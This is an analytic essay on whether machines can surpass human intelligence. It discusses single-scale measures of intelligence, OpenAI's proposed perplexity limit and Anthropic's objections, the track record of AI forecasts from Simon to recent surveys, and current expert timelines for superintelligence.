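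By Bostrom's definition, a superintelligence must come close to Machine A's position in virtually all domains. It must also be *greatly* better than humans, which a ranking alone can't show. But each field can measure the gap in its own units, such as the odds of winning at chess or the hours it takes to find a fault in a program. Genewein and colleagues' standard compares a machine with tens of thousands of experts working for ten years, so it doesn't need a scale of intelligence.

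A common factor would still make superintelligence more likely. Suppose a machine has a 90% chance of beating people at each of ten abilities. If the chances are independent, it has only a 35% chance of beating them at all ten. If the abilities rise together, a machine well ahead in some will probably be ahead in the others.

Kelly doubts that one machine could be the best at everything, because engineers always face trade-offs. A Swiss army knife does many jobs, but none as well as a specialised tool. Such trade-offs are a good reason to expect specialised programs to remain the best at particular tasks. But a superintelligence only has to outperform people, not every other program, and it could have far more computing power than a brain. It could also use the specialised programs, as the Claude models did to design proteins.

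MIRI prefers Chalmers's version of the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which he doesn't mention intelligence. He claims that systems good at programming will create better ones, and that other reasoning abilities will improve along with programming ability. MIRI also notes that Bostrom himself suggests replacing the single number with a profile of many abilities.

This avoids treating intelligence as a single dimension, but difficulties remain. Suppose programming ability goes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 over five generations, while planning goes 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, 1.9375. Both rise every time, so they are correlated, but planning will never reach 2 if the pattern continues. An explosion in programming therefore leads to superintelligence only if the other abilities rise far enough with it. Chalmers also needs units for programming ability to say that it explodes.

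Nobody therefore needs a single scale of intelligence to answer whether machines can surpass people. Claims about the shape of progress do need one, including the claim that intelligence will grow exponentially. Some of the critics' claims need one too. Geist can't show that returns to computing diminish without saying how the returns are measured. Kelly says that nobody has a measure of intelligence, but also that intelligence is not growing exponentially "no matter how you measure it". If there is no measure, he has no more basis for this claim than Bostrom has for the opposite.

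### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed using a single number to set limits on AI. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the abilities of modern AI come mostly from one process, training a model to predict (or, equivalently, compress) a very large amount of data. He wants laboratories to compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well they predict text. OpenAI calls perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ", according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

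Under Pachocki's proposal, laboratories would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki didn't say where the first limit should be.

OpenAI also published scores for its own models as the logarithm of perplexity, where lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that groundbreaking results in mathematics began at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's uncertainty was about equal to a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and that of the model at 0.76 to a choice among 2.1. Nobody could have predicted from those two numbers how different the models would be. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI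 Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Yudkowsky's comment that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which scores.

The scores have recently fallen much faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data and found a fall of about 0.022 a year up to early 2026 and 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. OpenAI measured all the models on the same text, taken from its own code, so this is good evidence that they got better at predicting that text. But a fall of 0.01 may bring a much bigger gain in ability at one score than at another, so their capability didn't necessarily grow seven times as fast.

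Anthropic replied in December. Kaplan welcomed the data, published Anthropic's own curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that perplexity has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The main one is that it measures a model before reinforcement learning. Anthropic compared OpenAI's scores with an index of capability that combines many benchmarks. 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, gives these figures:

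| Model | Logarithm of perplexity | Capability index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost equal perplexity but are 22 points apart on the index. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 is a worse problem for the proposal because it beats o3 on perplexity but loses to it on the index, and changing the units can't reconcile the two rankings.

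*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that a model can also score better on perplexity while making more mistakes. Suppose two models answer ten yes-or-no questions. The first gives the right answer a probability of 55% every time, so it gets every question right, with an average log loss of 0.60. The second gives the right answer 99% nine times and 10% once. It gets one question wrong, but its average log loss is 0.24, which gives it the better perplexity score.

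Comparing laboratories is harder still. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, explains that OpenAI and Anthropic test their models on different data and in different units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could solve this fairly easily with a shared set of test data. They worry more about cheating. For example, a model that gave the letter Z no chance of appearing would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one.

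A perplexity limit only has to separate the models that may go ahead from those that may not, so it does not need equal units. But it does have to stop the more dangerous models, and a limit between 0.876 and 0.90 would have allowed o3 and stopped the less capable GPT-4.5. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity leaves out advances made after the first stage of training, and wants to combine it with other measurements. Larsen and colleagues think today's models might already be good enough for further training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers, without any improvement in perplexity. They still support a limit, because it would slow development and laboratories could add other restrictions later.

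## What past forecasts can support

Part of Geist's case is a record of promises that AI researchers failed to keep. Geist begins it with a speech that Herbert Simon gave to operations researchers in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957, which appeared in print as Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). Simon announced that the world already had "machines that think, that learn and that create", and made four predictions for the next ten years:

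- A computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it.
- A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about such programs.

Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount that psychologists and mathematicians heavily criticized the speech. Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes one person who read about the chess program behind the first prediction and laughed, "because I knew too much about chess".

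Simon went further in 1965, when he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, predicted in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation". In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years, but Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him. The table adds forecasts by Alan Turing and Vernor Vinge.

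| Forecast | Date given | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turing, 1950: after five minutes of typed conversation, people will mistake a computer for a person 30% of the time | 2000 | Missed. In a 2025 experiment, people took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: chess champion | 1967 | Missed by 30 years |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: important new theorem | 1967 | Missed. A program proved the Robbins conjecture in algebra in 1996, and more important theorems followed in 2026 |
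| Simon and Newell, 1957: music | 1967 | Missed. In 1997 an audience took a program's imitation of Bach for the real thing |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: psychology | 1967 | Missed, and still untrue |
| Simon, 1965: any work a man can do | 1985 | Missed, and still untrue |
| Minsky, 1967: AI substantially solved | About 1997 | Missed |
| Minsky, 1970 (disputed): average human intelligence | 1973 to 1978 | Missed |
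| Vinge, 1993: the means to create superhuman intelligence | 2023 | Missed, though Vinge also gave 2030 as an outer limit |

All nine forecasts missed their dates, but at least three came true later. In an email exchange (Rapaport and Simon 1998), Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. That is far too generous, since the chess prediction took four times as long to come true as he had said, though he was right that a computer could do it.

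Optimistic AI forecasts still often miss their dates. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed five well-known predictions as settled. Only the prediction that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The four misses included Geoffrey Hinton's claim that AI would soon make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, so its sample probably makes forecasters look worse than they are.

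### The sceptics' record

Sceptics have seldom given dates, which makes their record harder to check. The most famous case is Hubert Dreyfus on chess. He wrote in a 1965 paper for RAND that no program could yet play even amateur chess, which was fair at the time. In 1967 he played the chess program Mac Hack and lost. People often say he had predicted that no computer would ever play well, but he denied it.

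Still, Dreyfus's reasoning suggested that chess programs would not get far. He argued that a chess master sees at once which part of the board matters, while a program has to count out the possible moves, whose number grows exponentially with each move ahead. But Deep Blue won mainly by counting out moves. His broader claim, that programs built from explicit rules would stall on common sense, held up much better, and Cyc's long struggle supports it.

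| Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- |
| David Levy, a chess master, 1968: no program will beat him in a match within ten years | Right. He won the last match of the bet in 1978, then lost 4–0 to the program Deep Thought in 1989 |
| Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, 1979: a program that can beat anyone at chess will not be just a chess program | Wrong in 1997 |
| Piet Hut, an astrophysicist, 1997: a computer may need a hundred years to beat people at Go | Wrong after 19 years |
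| Walsh, 2016: superhuman AI in 30 or 40 years | Still open |

Levy, who had bet on a delay, has the best record of these. Hofstadter's forecast failed because he overestimated how much general intelligence chess requires, so the machine that proved him wrong was less impressive than he would have expected.

Walsh gave a range of 2046 to 2056, which is still 20 to 30 years away. His 2018 book, *2062*, is named after the year by which the experts he had surveyed gave even odds of human-level AI. No system in 2026 outperforms people in virtually all domains, so neither forecast has been proved wrong. But in 2016 Walsh doubted that a machine good at a task such as proving mathematical identities could improve its own learning algorithm. Machines have since become better at both than he probably expected, so his dates are more likely to be too late than too early.

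The clearest recent errors have been of this kind. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences. Their median estimate was that it would take until about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize. AI solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than that estimate. Simon and Newell's chess forecast was wrong by about as many years, but they had expected success too early.

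Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, reports his own failed forecasts. He had given such a solution a 7% chance of arriving by December 2027. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting political events, did worse than AI experts. The heads of AI companies were somewhat too optimistic, and Todd's rule is that what they promised in six months arrived in six to 18 months.

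Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output by now. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for benchmarks of AI research was mostly accurate. The large errors were in mathematics and other fields where a program can check the answers, so those errors are a poor guide to how wrong forecasters will be about tasks such as running a hospital.

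### A study of 95 forecasts

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*, tried to judge such forecasts as a group. They used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a time for the arrival of human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the middle of the range if the forecaster gave one, or the year to which the forecaster gave a 50% chance.

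The study reached four main findings:

- The forecasts varied so widely that gaps of fifty years between experts were common.
- Of 62 forecasts labelled as expert, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. Of the 33 others, 13 (39%) did.
- The 15 forecasts whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern.
- Forecasters did not tend to predict that AI would arrive just before their own deaths. Kevin Kelly had proposed this as a law in 2007, but only 12 of the 55 forecasts that could test it fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

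Armstrong and Sotala had expected experts to do badly, because people develop good judgement when they make many similar predictions and soon learn whether they were right. Someone who predicts human-level AI gets no such feedback. They also distinguished progress by "grind", which is fairly predictable, from progress by insight, which is not. Their example of a problem that needs insight was the Riemann hypothesis. In 2012 they took its age as a hint that it probably wasn't about to be solved. Levent Alpöge and Claude proved it in November 2026.

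In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) showed that the comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a mistake. The public data recorded how each forecaster had reached the prediction, but not whether the forecaster was an expert. The entry "expert authority" appeared 62 times, exactly the number of supposed experts. An expert who gave reasons could therefore count as a non-expert. Ray Kurzweil, I. J. Good and three others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made the error.

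Armstrong then regrouped the forecasters, and AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* reports the results. Among researchers working specifically on general intelligence, 54% of forecasts fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. The groups are small, but these results don't support the claim that experts and non-experts make the same predictions. The preference for dates about twenty years away still appears in every group except the last.

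The database has another weakness, which matters more for Geist. It mostly contains predictions that people chose to publish, and someone who expects a breakthrough soon has more reason to publish. In 1972 Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists, and most, correctly, did not expect human-level AI within 40 years. So the promises that historians quote were not what the field as a whole believed, at least in the 1970s.

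### From delay to impossibility

The argument from this history is that researchers have expected human-level AI many times and have always been wrong, so they will be wrong again. A simple rule due to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace shows how much a run of failures can prove by itself. Suppose there has been the same unknown chance of success in every year since 1956, when AI research got its name, and that any value of this chance seemed equally likely at the start. After n years without success, the chance of another m years without it is

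(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

After 70 years of failure, this gives a 71/101, or about 70%, chance of another 30, which leaves about a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2056. A longer run of failures would lower that 30%, but no finite run could bring it to zero. The calculation ignores everything else known about AI, including the growth of computing, so it is not a serious forecast. It does show that past failures alone support "probably not soon" but fall well short of supporting "impossible".

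Past forecasts have also been wrong in both directions. If the optimists' failures are a reason to doubt the next promise, then the failed pessimistic predictions about chess, Go and the Millennium problems are a reason to doubt the next claim that machines can't do something. Both inferences are weak without some explanation of why the earlier predictions failed.

Geist's account of past failures mostly concerns programs such as the General Problem Solver, whose rules and knowledge people supplied by hand. Language models learn from text, so we can learn little about them from those programs' failures. Dreyfus criticized the same kind of program. He was more sympathetic to neural networks when researchers returned to them in the 1980s, though he doubted that they would succeed soon.

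Neural networks have disappointed people too. In July 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected the perceptron, an early neural network, to lead to a computer that could walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. Geist mentions a second wave of disillusionment in the 1990s. A sceptic can fairly cite these cases, along with the self-driving cars that failed to arrive by 2020.

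But some of these failures depended on size. Walsh quotes Yann LeCun as saying that neural networks had not broken records in speech recognition earlier because "they were not big enough". The networks that succeeded were similar to the ones that had failed, but they were larger and had more data and computing power. A failure at one scale is therefore weak evidence about what will happen at a scale thousands of times larger. It is better evidence about problems that increasing scale has not reduced, such as a model's inability to keep learning after training.

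Geist accepts that machines can reach the human level and places the barrier above it. But nearly all of Geist's cases are of machines falling short of people, so even if they are all accurate, they don't directly show a barrier above that level. The relevant cases would be machines that reached the human level at something and then stopped improving. In chess and Go, machines kept improving after they reached it. A year and a half after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, DeepMind reported that a new version, AlphaGo Zero, had won 100 games to 0 against the version that played Lee.

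These systems are narrow, and general capability might reach a limit that game-playing ability doesn't. But a limit just above human ability would be a strange coincidence. Walsh argues that human intelligence is one point on a wide spectrum, and that nothing special need happen when machines pass it. He uses this to dispute that passing it would set off an intelligence explosion, but it is an equally good reason to doubt that progress would stop there.

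Armstrong and Sotala recommend asking which observations an impossibility claim would rule out. Their example is a theorem about learning that rules out a "universal intelligence", one that does better than average in every possible environment. The theorem is compatible with a program that outperforms every human in every situation a human will ever meet, so it rules out almost nothing that people care about, even though it seems to rule out AI altogether. The results on intractable problems that Geist cites rule out somewhat more, but they are also compatible with a machine that meets Bostrom's definition.

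### What experts expect now

Sceptics often cite a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025 with a report by a panel of 24 researchers. TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* reports that 76% of 475 AI researchers thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would lead to artificial general intelligence. About two-thirds of the respondents worked at universities, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. The panel's reasons included poor long-term planning, lack of memory for past events, and inability to learn continuously.

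The result is weaker evidence about superintelligence than the percentage suggests. The question was whether present methods would be enough, so a researcher who expected a new method next year could answer "very unlikely". The question also gave no date. The methods have changed since then. Much of the progress has come from reinforcement learning and long chains of reasoning, which were new when the panel was at work.

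AI researchers who are asked for dates give very different answers to similar questions. In a survey of 2,778 of them in the autumn of 2023, respondents gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked about fully automating every occupation, they gave even odds by 2116. A machine that can do every task can do every job, so the 69-year gap must come largely from the wording.

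In a later survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the Forecasting Research Institute questioned experts and superforecasters in April and May 2026. It defined general intelligence as AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical work at no more than five times the human cost. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports a median date of 2050. Lee contrasts this with the *State of AI Report 2026*, whose last prediction is "AGI 2027", with no definition to score it against. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months. They answered before the autumn's results in mathematics.

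Those results changed some minds, including that of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He had long argued that models' inability to learn on the job would hold them back, and earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

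Patel's main argument is an analogy between mathematics and AI research. Models have advanced fastest on well-defined mathematical problems, and the philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is little evidence they can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research, because a laboratory needs to know whether a change makes training more efficient, not have a beautiful theory of why. He also cites METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic and found that the company was progressing on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the increase.

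METR's finding is good evidence that AI is speeding up some research. The analogy is weaker evidence, because a computer can check a proof with little computation, while testing an idea about training may take a large share of a laboratory's chips. Patel changed his mind in about three months, which shows how unsettled informed opinion is. Forecasters who publish regular estimates have also revised them quickly. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months.

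Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, puts the chance that software alone will drive an intelligence explosion in the next three years at 10% to 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50% (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil doubts that better AI researchers could keep making large gains from a fixed stock of chips and data. His median date for full automation is 2040. An earlier interview with him and Tamay Besiroglu was titled *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*.

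Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree, as Walsh and Bostrom did, about how fast the feedback from AI research will be. Neither suggests that machines will stop near the human level. Their forecasts could be as wrong as Simon's, and the spread between 2027 and 2050 is a reason not to put much confidence in any single date. Some of the forecasts can be checked soon. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027. For the same year, Erdil predicts AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.
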